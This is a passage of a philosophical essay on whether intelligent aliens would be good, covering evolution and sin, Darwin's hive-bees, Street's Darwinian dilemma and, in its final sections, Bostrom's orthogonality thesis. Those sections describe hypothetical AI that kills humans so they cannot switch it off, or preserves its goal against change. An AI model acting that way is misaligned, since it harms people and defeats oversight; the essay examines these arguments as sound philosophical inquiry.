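Kracher admires Lewis's novels as stories but thinks they fail as moral lessons, because he thinks the creatures in them could not exist. He adapts a parable by the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor boasts to a saddler about his imaginative new design for a saddle. The saddler replies that he would have just as much imagination if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather. Lewis's sinless species are elegant, but real aliens would have to evolve, and Kracher argues that evolution would not produce them:

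1. Living things multiply until they run short of something, such as food or space, and then compete for it.
2. Natural selection works because they have more offspring than it takes to replace the parents, and not all of the offspring can succeed.
3. Where animals can store what they need, evolution favours hoarding as insurance against shortages, as it has in squirrels.
4. Reason evolves slowly too, so no species leaps from ordinary animal life to a mind that can overcome all its inherited instincts.
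5. Intelligent species will therefore inherit a wish for more than they need.

To live like Malacandrans, they would have to suppress this wish so thoroughly that they felt no frustration. Kracher concludes that outside forces can't have added the desire for repetition to an innocent nature, on Earth or anywhere else.

A small calculation shows how easily restraint can disappear. Suppose that 99 per cent of a species have only as many young as their planet can feed. The other 1 per cent carry an inherited variant that makes them take more than their share and leaves them with 10 per cent more surviving offspring. Carriers start out at a ratio of 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.1. The two groups are equal after *t* generations, where

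1.1^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48.

If a generation lasts 25 years, the variant goes from 1 per cent of the population to half of it in about 1,200 years, and it reaches 99 per cent after 97 generations. Even an advantage of 1 per cent would bring it to half in about 460 generations, or 11,500 years, which is a short time in the history of most species. No individual has to become greedier for this to happen, because the descendants of the greedy come to outnumber everyone else's.

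### How much the objection rules out

The calculation assumes that taking more leads to more surviving offspring, which isn't always true. A bird that hatches more chicks than it can feed may raise fewer than a bird that lays fewer eggs, and on a dying planet small, well-fed families might do best. But selection would then favour restraint only as far as it served the parents' own descendants, which falls short of the innocence Lewis had in mind. The Malacandrans might also remove the advantage of taking more by punishing anyone who took too much, but if they needed such punishments, some of them would presumably still want too much.

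Kracher's argument also covers only beings whose desires are largely as natural selection left them. A civilisation that could alter its own brains might change those desires, and some writers on old civilisations hope for deliberate moral enhancement of this kind. The argument doesn't rule that out, although the beings choosing the changes would still have the old desires.

More importantly, a being can inherit a temptation without acting wrongly. When Ransom wants the second fruit and doesn't eat it, he judges correctly by his own standards and acts on that judgement, which is all that being flawless requires. An evolved species could in principle feel every temptation that humans feel and never give in. Kracher's argument is against the possibility of beings who feel no temptation to excess, and it doesn't extend to beings who always resist it.

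Temptation makes a perfect record unlikely. If a being has a 99.9 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, independent of the others, its chance of resisting 1,000 in a row is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. Its chance of resisting 10,000 in a row is about 1 in 22,000. On a planet of such beings, some would lapse every day, but they would still behave far better than we do. Evolution is therefore a good reason to doubt that aliens are flawless, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they are better than us.

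### Theological replies

Kracher grants that his argument would fail if reason overruled the old instincts as soon as it appeared, though he finds such a jump "wildly implausible". A believer can answer that God could bring it about. Lewis had suggested something similar for humans in *The Problem of Pain* (1940), where God perfects an animal body over long ages and then gives it a new kind of consciousness with full control over its appetites. Lewis treats the Fall as the loss of that control. If God did this on Earth, he could have done it on other planets, and biological evidence can't rule that out. But the aliens' goodness would then come from God's intervention, so we could not infer it from their age or intelligence.

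Christians also disagree about whether an inclination to sin is already sinful, though they generally hold that Jesus faced temptation without sinning. In the Augsburg Confession of 1530, the Lutherans called the inherited flaw, including this inclination, truly sin. At the Council of Trent in 1546, Catholic bishops declared that the inclination that remains after baptism comes from sin and leads to sin but is not itself sin in the proper sense. An evolved alien who felt such an inclination and always resisted it might therefore count as sinless by one Christian standard and not by another.

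Some theologians would rather revise the doctrine of the Fall. Kracher notes that Jerry Korsmeyer and Patricia Williams reached conclusions about original sin much like his without discussing aliens. If no species ever had a perfect state to fall from, it is a mistake to look for unfallen aliens, and we should ask how well a species has learned to manage the desires it inherited.

Lewis thinks there may be different kinds and degrees of fallenness, and that God may have used different means of redemption for them, which we would probably not recognise even if we heard of them. This suggests that a species might also have started out as badly as we did and recovered further, which would make it better than us even though it was never innocent. Lewis doesn't claim that any such species exists. He recalls that Augustine decided the theological position of satyrs and one-footed men could wait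 until somebody found some, and he thinks this question can wait too.

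## Darwin's hive-bees and the origin of alien values

Kracher objected to Lewis's sinless planets because he thought evolution would leave any intelligent species wanting more than it needs. Long before, Charles Darwin had raised a broader doubt about whether two intelligent species would develop the same conscience.

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin argues that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to a human's. Social animals enjoy company, feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. A clever one also remembers what it has done. Hunger can briefly overpower the social instinct, but hunger passes and leaves only a faint memory, while the social instinct is always there. An animal that snatched food from a companion will therefore feel dissatisfied when it remembers doing so. Once the group has language,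 it can tell each member how to behave, and habit makes obedience easier. The animal then has an "inward monitor", a sense of which impulse it ought to have followed.

Any strong and lasting social instinct could supply the monitor's advice. Darwin therefore doesn't expect other intelligent social animals to have exactly our moral sense, just as animals may have a sense of beauty and still admire very different things. As an extreme case, he supposes that people were reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would then "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

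Real honeybees do something close to both. In autumn the workers, who are all female, drive the males out of the hive to die, and a queen may try to kill young queens that could replace her. Darwin is asking what creatures with such instincts would think of those instincts if they became as intelligent as we are. He doesn't suggest that real bees feel a sense of duty.

### Cobbe's protest

The Irish philosopher Frances Power Cobbe thought this the saddest doctrine in Darwin's book, and replied to it in "Darwinism in Morals" (1871), an essay that Alison Stone includes in *Frances Power Cobbe* (2022). Cobbe accepted that duties vary with circumstances. If nobody needed food, nobody would have a duty to feed the hungry, and immortals could not murder one another. She compared ethics to geometry. We know from geometry that a triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height,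 but we have to measure a particular field to find out whether the theorem applies to it. Similarly, she thought, we know by intuition that we should love our neighbour, and we learn from experience what our neighbour needs. The inhabitants of another world might act on the same principle of benevolence by doing things that nobody does here.

But Cobbe could not count worker bees' killing of their brothers as benevolent. She took Darwin to mean that the bees' principles would be the reverse of ours. She had thought of conscience as a compass needle that wavers but normally points to one true pole, and now there seemed to be no pole. For all we could tell, even God's code might include every cruelty. Until then she had found the habits of bees bearable because an animal without a moral sense is as guiltless as a flood when it kills, but Darwin's bee would have a moral sense and kill with a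 clear conscience. *Darwin on the Descent of Man*, a review from the same year, also warns that if Darwin is right, our moral sense is the same kind of thing as the instincts of ants.

Cobbe also objected that if useful killing could turn into a sacred duty, someone should have seen it happen. She believed that the people of Tierra del Fuego had long eaten their grandparents and that Chinese parents had long drowned babies, but she had never heard that either group did so with a proud sense of duty. Her examples are poor, and historians have since rejected the stories about Tierra del Fuego. Even good examples would show little about Darwin's case, because human customs change within a species that keeps its human instincts, while his bee-people would have had different instincts from the start.

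Emma Darwin passed on her husband's answer in April 1871, in the letter *From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*. She explained that, in his view, an intelligent bee would still live by the principle of acting for the good of others in its community. Darwin was therefore claiming less than Cobbe feared. He thought the bees would have a conscience that served their community and might lead them to do things that appal us. He did not claim that killing brothers would be right, or that nothing is really right or wrong.

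The philosopher Henry Sidgwick also thought that Cobbe had misunderstood. According to Stone, he took Darwin to be making the harmless point that different actions promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But Sidgwick was sure that a "superior bee" would look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this in his second edition, pointing out that many human societies had limited theirs by killing baby girls.

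Darwin's reply does not entirely remove Cobbe's worry. He says she overlooks that bees acquired their instincts for the good of the community, but a drone belongs to the community too, and killing him does him no good. Unlike Cobbe's benevolence, which is concerned with each neighbour, the bees' is concerned with the hive. This looks like a difference in principle, even if it isn't the complete reversal she feared.

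### When it pays to kill a brother

Biologists would now also question whether the bees' instincts evolved simply for the good of the hive. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that an instinct to help a relative tends to spread when

*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, *c* is the number the helper loses by giving it, and *r* is their relatedness. Roughly, relatedness is the chance that the relative carries a copy, inherited from a recent shared ancestor, of any given gene in the helper.

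Hamilton's rule explains the killing that shocked Cobbe. A worker's relatedness to her brother is 0.25. In spring, a drone may mate with a young queen and have many descendants, so the benefit *b* is large and raising him is worthwhile. By autumn few queens are left to mate with, so *b* is close to zero, and he is still eating honey that the hive needs for the winter. Multiplied by 0.25, the benefit no longer outweighs the loss of that honey. The same worker can therefore help to raise drones in May and throw them out in October.

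Honeybee workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Other workers often eat these eggs. Whether this benefits the egg-eater's genes depends on how many males the queen mated with.

A male bee has a mother but no father, and he has only one set of genes, which he passes on whole to every daughter. A female has two sets, one from each parent. Take a gene at random from a worker:

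- There is a 1/2 chance that it came from her mother, and then a 1/2 chance that her mother also passed it to any particular brother. Her relatedness to a brother is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25.
- If the gene came from her father, a full sister certainly has it too. If it came from her mother, the sister has it with a chance of 1/2. The sister passes on half of her genes to a son, so the worker's relatedness to that son is (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) × 1/2 = 0.375.
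- A half-sister has a different father, so she can share only the mother's genes. The worker's relatedness to a half-sister's son is (1/2 × 1/2) × 1/2 = 0.125.

If a queen mates with *n* unrelated males who father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*. Suppose eating another worker's egg makes room for one more of the queen's sons, with no other loss.

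| Males the queen mated with | Relatedness to a brother | Average relatedness to another worker's son | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Leaving the egg |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Neither |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.175 | Eating the egg |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Eating the egg |

Honeybee queens usually mate with ten or more males, so the calculation predicts the egg-eating. Relatedness isn't the whole explanation, though. Workers in some species eat one another's eggs even when their queen mated only once, perhaps because workers who lay eggs do less other work.

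Suppose that two such species become intelligent and acquire consciences as Darwin described. Workers in one species would think it wrong to destroy another worker's egg, while workers in the other would feel guilty if they didn't. Each species might consider the other depraved, although their histories differ only in how often their queens mated.

Hamilton's rule fits both species, but it isn't a moral principle they share. The bees need not know the rule to act as they do, just as human parents don't love their children because of a calculation about genes. The rule predicts which instincts tend to spread, but gives no reason to approve of them. So Cobbe could not use it as the fixed principle she wanted to find behind varying customs.

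### Ruse on Andromeda

The philosopher of biology Michael Ruse asked a similar question about aliens in the title of a 1985 essay, "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" Ruse regards morality as an adaptation that helps social animals cooperate. On this view, intelligent aliens who lived in groups might well have rules about fairness and returning favours, because they would face some of the same problems we do. Their rules about sex would be harder to guess, because they depend more on how a species reproduces.

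Cobbe distinguishes principles from their application, and Andromedans could differ from us in either. They might reproduce as many fish do, by releasing eggs and sperm into the water. Using someone's eggs without asking might then harm nobody, and humans could agree that it was not wrong without changing their principles. But if Andromedan victims resist and suffer as human victims do, and Andromedans sincerely see nothing wrong with that, they disagree with us about whether such suffering matters.

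Ruse thinks no standard outside the two species could settle a disagreement of this second sort. In a 1986 paper, he and the biologist E. O. Wilson argued that an intelligent species could evolve rules that it considered highly moral but that humans would find repugnant, such as rules favouring cannibalism or killing one's parents. They concluded that no moral principles exist apart from the nature of particular species.

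The example doesn't establish that conclusion. Our ability to count presumably evolved as well, and a species that evolved to think that two and two make five would be wrong. The moral realist can say the same about Andromedans who approve of rape. To rule out this reply, a critic has to show that evolution undermines moral knowledge in a way that it doesn't undermine knowledge of arithmetic.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

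The philosopher Sharon Street tries to show this. Her target is realism about value in general, not just about morality. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues as follows:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or that it had something to do with them.
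3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been astonishingly lucky.
4. If it had something to do with them, selection must have favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths, and that is a poor scientific explanation.
5. So we should give up realism about value.

Street supports the claim about natural selection by pointing out that people almost everywhere value their own survival, feel more obligation to their own children than to strangers, and think they should repay kindness. A creature that took kinship as a reason to attack someone would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that a favour calls for one in return. Street thinks selection shaped simpler feelings that something is called for, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that human reflection started from these feelings. She doesn't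 think genes dictate moral beliefs.

Street's examples resemble Darwin's. If we had evolved more like lions, men would often feel that they ought to kill another man's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only when it was useful to the community. She grants that the details of these evolutionary stories are speculative, but her argument depends only on the claim that very different instincts would have led to very different considered judgements.

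Street argues that if natural selection had nothing to do with moral truth, we are like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides carry the boat. They might arrive, but only by chance. The obvious reply is that humans can reason, as sailors can use a compass. Street answers that we can test a value judgement only against other value judgements, so if evolution distorted nearly all of them, we would be checking one distorted judgement against another.

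The realist may say that evolution helped us to see moral truths. But while an animal clearly benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, it is much harder to see how an independent truth about value could affect its survival. Street has a simpler explanation. Ancestors who thought they should look after their children did so, and therefore had more surviving children. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse, which the realist presumably doesn't want to call moral insight.

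Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things. People can still make moral mistakes, because a judgement may not hold up against the rest of what they value. Lion-people could make such mistakes too, but if their approval of infanticide survived all the reflection they could give it, then on Street's view they would not be missing any independent truth.

Not every realist accepts that the dilemma weakens realism. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, considers separately what follows if a certain value claim is true or false. He argues that realists have a defensible answer in both cases, and that Darwin's theory therefore adds nothing to any worries they already had about moral knowledge.

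Street's argument changes what we could learn from agreeing with aliens. Selection would probably lead both humans and aliens to believe that parents should care for their young, even if there were no such moral truth. This agreement would therefore give a realist little evidence that two species had independently discovered the same truth. We would learn more from an agreement that selection could not easily explain.

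### Could a bee work out impartiality?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that selection doesn't explain belief in universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's from what Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Hauskeller (2015) explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* that Sidgwick never managed to show that reason requires impartiality, because it seemed just as rational to pursue one's own interests. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* that a reply to Street can also settle Sidgwick's problem in favour of impartiality.

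*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, as Crisp (2025) reports it, argues that Darwin's example of the hive-bees may cast doubt on common-sense rules about brothers and daughters, but not on the abstract principle of benevolence. Evolution easily explains why we favour ourselves and our families, but it doesn't easily explain why anyone would think that a stranger's good matters just as much. Reasoning in general helps animals to survive, however, and a creature that can reason may come to understand things that are of no use to its genes, as people do in advanced mathematics. If the principle of benevolence is a necessary truth, rational beings should tend to discover it wherever they evolved. Sidgwick's superior bee might then realise that her brothers matter as much as she does.

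Street considers a similar suggestion, that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability, as astrophysics presumably is. She replies that recognising independent truths about value would take a highly specialised ability, which is no more likely than the human eye to be an accidental by-product. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that recognising these truths takes only ordinary reason. Street would then ask which value judgements the reasoning starts from.

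Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, objects more specifically that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. We need other beliefs for that, such as the belief that pain is bad. Selection explains that belief better than almost any other, because an animal that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation undermines our belief that we may favour our families, it should also undermine our belief that suffering is bad. If it doesn't undermine the belief about suffering, de Lazari-Radek and Singer need another argument against favouring families.

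Kahane's objection is especially serious for predictions about aliens. Suppose an intelligent worker bee becomes completely impartial. She still has to decide what is good for a drone. If she thinks the best thing for any bee is to be useful to the hive, she may sincerely conclude that he is better off dead once he is no longer useful, and that the same would be true of her. So two species could be equally impartial and still treat their members in opposite ways.

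A defender of universal benevolence could reply that anyone can tell pain is bad by feeling it, without help from evolution. Street thinks pain is bad partly because the creature feeling it dislikes the sensation. She mentions patients who say that after taking certain drugs, they still have the sensation but it no longer bothers them. Even so, a drone's hatred of being stung gives his sisters something to consider, whatever they think the hive is for. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would still have to show that his dislike gives the sisters a reason to stop.

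Crisp partly agrees with them. He finds it undeniable that, if everything else is equal, there is a reason to produce more happiness rather than less. He imagines visiting one planet whose rational inhabitants will waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good, and he has more doubts about the first group's rationality. But he points out that someone who favours her own children can also claim that her principle is self-evident, and he suspects that most rational humans would agree with her. He is also unpersuaded by the appeal to the world's moral traditions, because their principles of beneficence are mostly about particular roles or returning benefits, and are very far from complete impartiality.

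Reasoning might therefore lead humans and bee-people to some of the same principles, though this is far from certain. Those principles would be very abstract, and the two species could still disagree about specific questions, such as whether to kill drones in autumn.

### What biologists can predict about aliens

Biologists can predict some things about aliens without knowing what they are made of. In "Darwin's Aliens", Samuel Levin and colleagues at Oxford argue that complex aliens must be products of natural selection, because nothing else we know of builds complicated organisms out of simple ones. On Earth, the largest increases in complexity came when separate organisms joined and started to reproduce as a unit, as when single cells formed animals and some insects formed colonies. Such a union lasts only if the parts have little to gain from competing with one another. The cells of a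 human body cooperate because nearly all of them descend from one fertilised egg and carry the same genes. Levin and colleagues therefore expect complex aliens to consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that limits conflict.

This is a prediction about how aliens are put together, and it implies little about how they treat anyone else, just as the cooperation among a lion's cells doesn't stop the lion from killing cubs.

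The philosopher and biologist Kelly C. Smith tries to predict more in *What Can We Reasonably Predict Concerning Alien Religion and Ethics?* (2023). He starts from assumptions that fit current science, and hopes at least to show what we can't reasonably say. He considers bees, wasps and ants as a possible counterexample, since they cooperate by instinct. If pavement ants one day sent messages to other stars, he thinks we could reasonably conclude that they had either abandoned the hive system or turned each hive into an agent that deals with other hives.

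In Darwin's example, each bee has her own conscience and feels torn between impulses, so she is not much like a cell in a body. The same is true of her brother if he has a mind like hers. If the hive were the agent instead, killing a drone might be more like a body getting rid of cells it no longer needs, and the moral questions would be about how one hive treated another.

HuffPost's *Cultural Evolution, Extraterrestrials, and Active SETI* points out that evolution has no goal, so aliens will be aggressive if aggression works well where they live. It also mentions the anthropologist Doug Raybeck's suggestion that hunting poses difficult problems, which may favour intelligence in predators. If he is right, intelligent aliens may be more likely to descend from hunters than from grazers. This would still be weak evidence about their morals, since wolves hunt together and look after their young.

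*The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* is more optimistic, and suggests that simple reasoning could considerably narrow the range of values we should expect. But the aliens it discusses are artificial minds made by interstellar civilisations. Natural selection would have shaped those minds only indirectly, through their builders, so Hamilton's rule would be a poor guide to what they want.

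### Are the bees worse than us?

Most humans would say that sisters who kill their brothers are worse than sisters who don't. The bee-people could reply that a sister who feeds an idle brother while the hive starves is selfish or sentimental. They might add that they work all their lives for others, which few humans do. So far each side has only applied its own standard. Natural selection doesn't help us choose between them, because it produced both consciences in the same way and having more descendants is not a moral achievement.

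A realist can insist that either we or the bees are closer to the truth, but she can't show that we are by explaining where the bees' conscience came from, because the same kind of explanation applies to ours. She would have to argue about the drones themselves, for instance that they are afraid and want to live, and that this matters even when the hive is short of honey. That would be a moral argument, which the bees might not accept. Sidgwick was sure that a superior bee would want a gentler solution, but Darwin saw little reason to think so.

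## Bostrom's argument that intelligence can serve any goal

Sidgwick expected a superior bee to be gentler than her sisters because she would think better than they do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that an agent can think very well without wanting anything good. His best-known example is a machine far more intelligent than any human, whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. (An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means, as a commuter wants a train ticket.) The machine has nothing against people, but their bodies contain matter that it could turn into paperclips, and they might switch it off. It therefore kills them all, and its intelligence only makes it better at doing so.

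### What the thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any final goal could in principle have more or less any level of intelligence. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, almost every point on the graph stands for a possible agent. Bostrom says "more or less" because a very simple mind might have no room for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

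Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. This makes the thesis easier to accept, since the same skills can serve different ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that a fully rational being must also want sensible things. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be very good at planning, for instance at scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

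The thesis is about what is possible, not what is common. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people who worry about hostile AI for inferring what is common from what is possible. A brilliant paperclip maker or a brilliant, wicked alien could exist even if no one is ever likely to meet one. But if the thesis is right, anyone who infers that aliens are good because they are clever needs a reason to think that intelligence and goodness go together.

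### Aliens compared with artificial minds

Bostrom thinks aliens would be less strange than paperclip-making AIs. An alien presumably evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, predators and its young. A member of a social species might also be loyal to its group, resent those who take without giving, and worry about its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. Its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

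The thesis therefore leaves more room for odd machines than for odd aliens. But the motives Bostrom considers likely in aliens are not necessarily virtuous. Swift's horses were loyal to their own group, and Darwin's bees killed their brothers for the sake of the hive. We can doubt that cleverer aliens would be kinder to us without imagining that they love paperclips, because they might care about their own kind, as most social animals do, and be very good at planning.

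### Why a clever agent might keep a bad goal

A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible could be very intelligent and still never conclude that paperclips don't matter very much. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines such a machine wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from devoting itself to wetlands, it will keep its goal. A mother might similarly refuse a pill that would make her stop loving her children, even if she knew that she would feel perfectly happy about it afterwards.

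An agent's goals can sometimes give it a reason to change them. Häggström imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A stronger machine offers to build and look after 10^17 paperclips if the paperclip maker rewrites its own goal, and threatens to destroy the paperclip maker and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The paperclip maker agrees, for the sake of the paperclips. Bostrom mentions a more ordinary case. If others can inspect an agent's goals, it may make itself truly care about keeping its promises, because otherwise nobody will make deals with it. Intelligent aliens might become honest in this way without discovering any moral truth. But they would have this reason to be honest only with partners who could check their motives and had something to offer, and we may not be such partners.

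The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip-making machine couldn't recognize a more worthwhile goal and adopt it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so had never had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which a critic of Bostrom may doubt.

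### Three arguments that intelligence leads to goodness

Such a critic usually hopes that there is a moral truth, that clever beings will find it, and that it will change what they want. The hope rests on two premises:

1. Sufficiently intelligent beings discover what is right.
2. Discovering what is right moves them to do it.

Either premise could be true without the other. Häggström splits the premise about discovery into two claims, that there is a moral truth and that intelligent beings can learn it. He calls the full set of premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

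In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped mainly that people would discover what matters. He suggested that nearly all of them would come to similar beliefs about it if they knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. This was very important to him because he thought deep disagreement under these conditions would be a reason to doubt that there is anything to know. But he was thinking of humans, and anyone who extends his claim to aliens has to decide whether something like a bee's devotion to her hive is a distorting influence. If everything that prevents agreement counts as a distortion, the claim is trivially true. Parfit also thought that believing we have a reason to act is very different from being moved to act, so agreement alone would not make anyone behave well.

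Kant's mature ethics looks more promising for aliens, because he meant it to apply to all rational beings. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that we should act only on principles that we could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money by falsely promising to repay it can't will this, because if everybody did the same, nobody would believe such promises. A dishonest alien would be making the same mistake. Critics often object that an agent can plan well without caring whether anyone else could adopt its principles. And even if Kant's argument shows that morality binds all rational agents, they could still break its rules, as speeding drivers break the law. Kant thought that only a perfectly rational will would always comply, and that humans experience morality as a command because they also want other things.

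Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, read Kant as holding that more rational or intelligent beings have both better moral insight and better motives. But the two terms are not interchangeable here. Kant begins the *Groundwork* by warning that intelligence can do great harm in someone with a bad will, and that a scoundrel's coolness makes him more dangerous. He had apparently become less confident that intelligence brings morality than he was when he wrote about Saturn. He might have agreed with much of what Bostrom says about intelligence in the narrow sense of skill at planning.

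The philosopher Michael Huemer relies on history instead. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberal values, meaning that they increasingly treat people as moral equals, respect individual dignity and oppose needless violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Medieval courts could execute people for stealing cabbages. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with going to war to capture slaves, but every country has now outlawed slavery.

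Huemer thinks that these changes happened too fast for natural selection to explain them, and that they fit together too well to be a coincidence. He argues that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have discovered this step by step. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and once people had accepted this, later reformers could argue for tolerating atheists too. Huemer explains the end of slavery with milder versions of both premises. He argues that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, so people were likely to realise that slavery is unjust. Since people also tend to abolish what they generally regard as seriously unjust, they were then likely to abolish it.

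Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there has been such a trend, though he thinks it is less robust than Huemer suggests. He argues that we can explain it better without moral truths. The changes influenced one another, so it is less surprising that they went together. Societies also developed similar technologies and economies, learned from their history, noticed inconsistencies in their beliefs and needed rules that let larger groups cooperate. Huemer reasonably questions the appeal to inconsistencies. Someone who respects members of her own tribe is inconsistent in ignoring strangers only if there is no morally relevant difference between them, and he thinks that seeing that there is none takes moral insight. But people might also stop stressing the difference because they have begun to trade with the strangers. This is hard to settle because we have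 only one planet's history to study.

Even if Huemer is right, his evidence isn't really about intelligence. By his own account the changes were too quick for biological evolution, so the people who condemned slavery had much the same brains as the people who defended it. The abolitionists had more time and more arguments to build on. His claim that people abolish what they think unjust is about human beings, and a bee convinced that drones matter might not feel what an abolitionist felt.

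### Would knowing be enough?

Motivational internalism, which ties every sincere moral judgement to some motive, is the usual support for the claim that moral knowledge moves those who have it. Bostrom gives several reasons to think that his thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own:

- The agent may have other desires that are strong enough to override any motive its beliefs give it.
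- The agent may be extremely intelligent and never acquire the beliefs in question. It might lack a faculty that it would need to understand moral facts fully, as a gifted mathematician may be tone-deaf.
- The agent's mind may be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, although it still pursues its goal very effectively.

Anyone who has broken a diet has experienced an overriding desire. An alien insensitive to morality would be more worrying, because it might have no inner conflict for us to appeal to. Minds without beliefs or desires are harder to assess, and are probably more relevant to machines than to evolved creatures.

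In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung argues that people who find internalism reassuring have misunderstood it. Suppose an alien writes excellent papers on ethics, tells us that killing is wrong, and then kills us without hesitation. Internalists can accept that such a creature could exist. They would deny only that it sincerely judged killing to be wrong, perhaps because it used our moral words without meaning them.

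Internalism thus makes it easier to show that moral knowledge motivates people, but harder to show that clever beings have that knowledge. If a being must care about morality to count as knowing what is right, its cleverness doesn't guarantee that it knows. If it can know what is right without caring, it may not act on that knowledge. A defender of the hopeful view could insist that any sufficiently clever being would come to care, but this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove.

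In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of philosophers who specialise in these questions accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An alien might be healthy but not psychologically normal in the relevant sense.

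### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object that the argument for existential risk from superintelligent AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that such AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The argument concludes that such AI threatens humanity's existence. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but each in a different sense of "intelligence". They think a machine could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, which covers everything humans can do. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at pursuing a given goal. Beings with general intelligence, they argue, can also ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may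 decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved program for playing the board game Go. Some writers worry that such a program might realize it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, or by killing all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realize that some things are more important than winning at Go. Their question applies equally to aliens, since visitors who could build starships could surely ask themselves whether conquering Earth was worthwhile.

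Häggström replies that the program could certainly ask the question, but might not give the answer we would like. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to hold false beliefs, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. But if by "bad" the program means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the belief that killing everyone is bad is also false when the killing makes no difference to the number of wins, and an intelligent program will see this. A realist will answer that "bad" doesn't mean that. Häggström recognises that the dispute depends on what "bad" means, and says that most of his reasoning fails if the Moral Realism Tall Order is true. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out.

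Dung points out that Bostrom never said intelligence was independent of moral reasoning. A program might be the best in the world at answering moral questions and still not be motivated to act on its answers.

Müller and Cannon argue more convincingly that humans revise their goals. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause they took up as adults. Dung also suggests that machines may differ from humans because their training fixes their goals separately from their reasoning. But evolved aliens would probably be more like us, with many conflicting desires and no clear idea which are final, so they might well change their minds about how to live. That wouldn't always make them better, since people who reflect on their lives sometimes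 become kinder but sometimes talk themselves into joining a persecution.

Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI risk, with a way to picture the possibilities. A being's goals may shift as it reflects, until they settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, they could settle on almost anything. If the Tall Order is true, they could settle only on the moral truth. There might also be a few possible end points, in which case humans and bee-people could reflect indefinitely and never agree. Or the goals might never settle.

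### Evidence from existing AI systems

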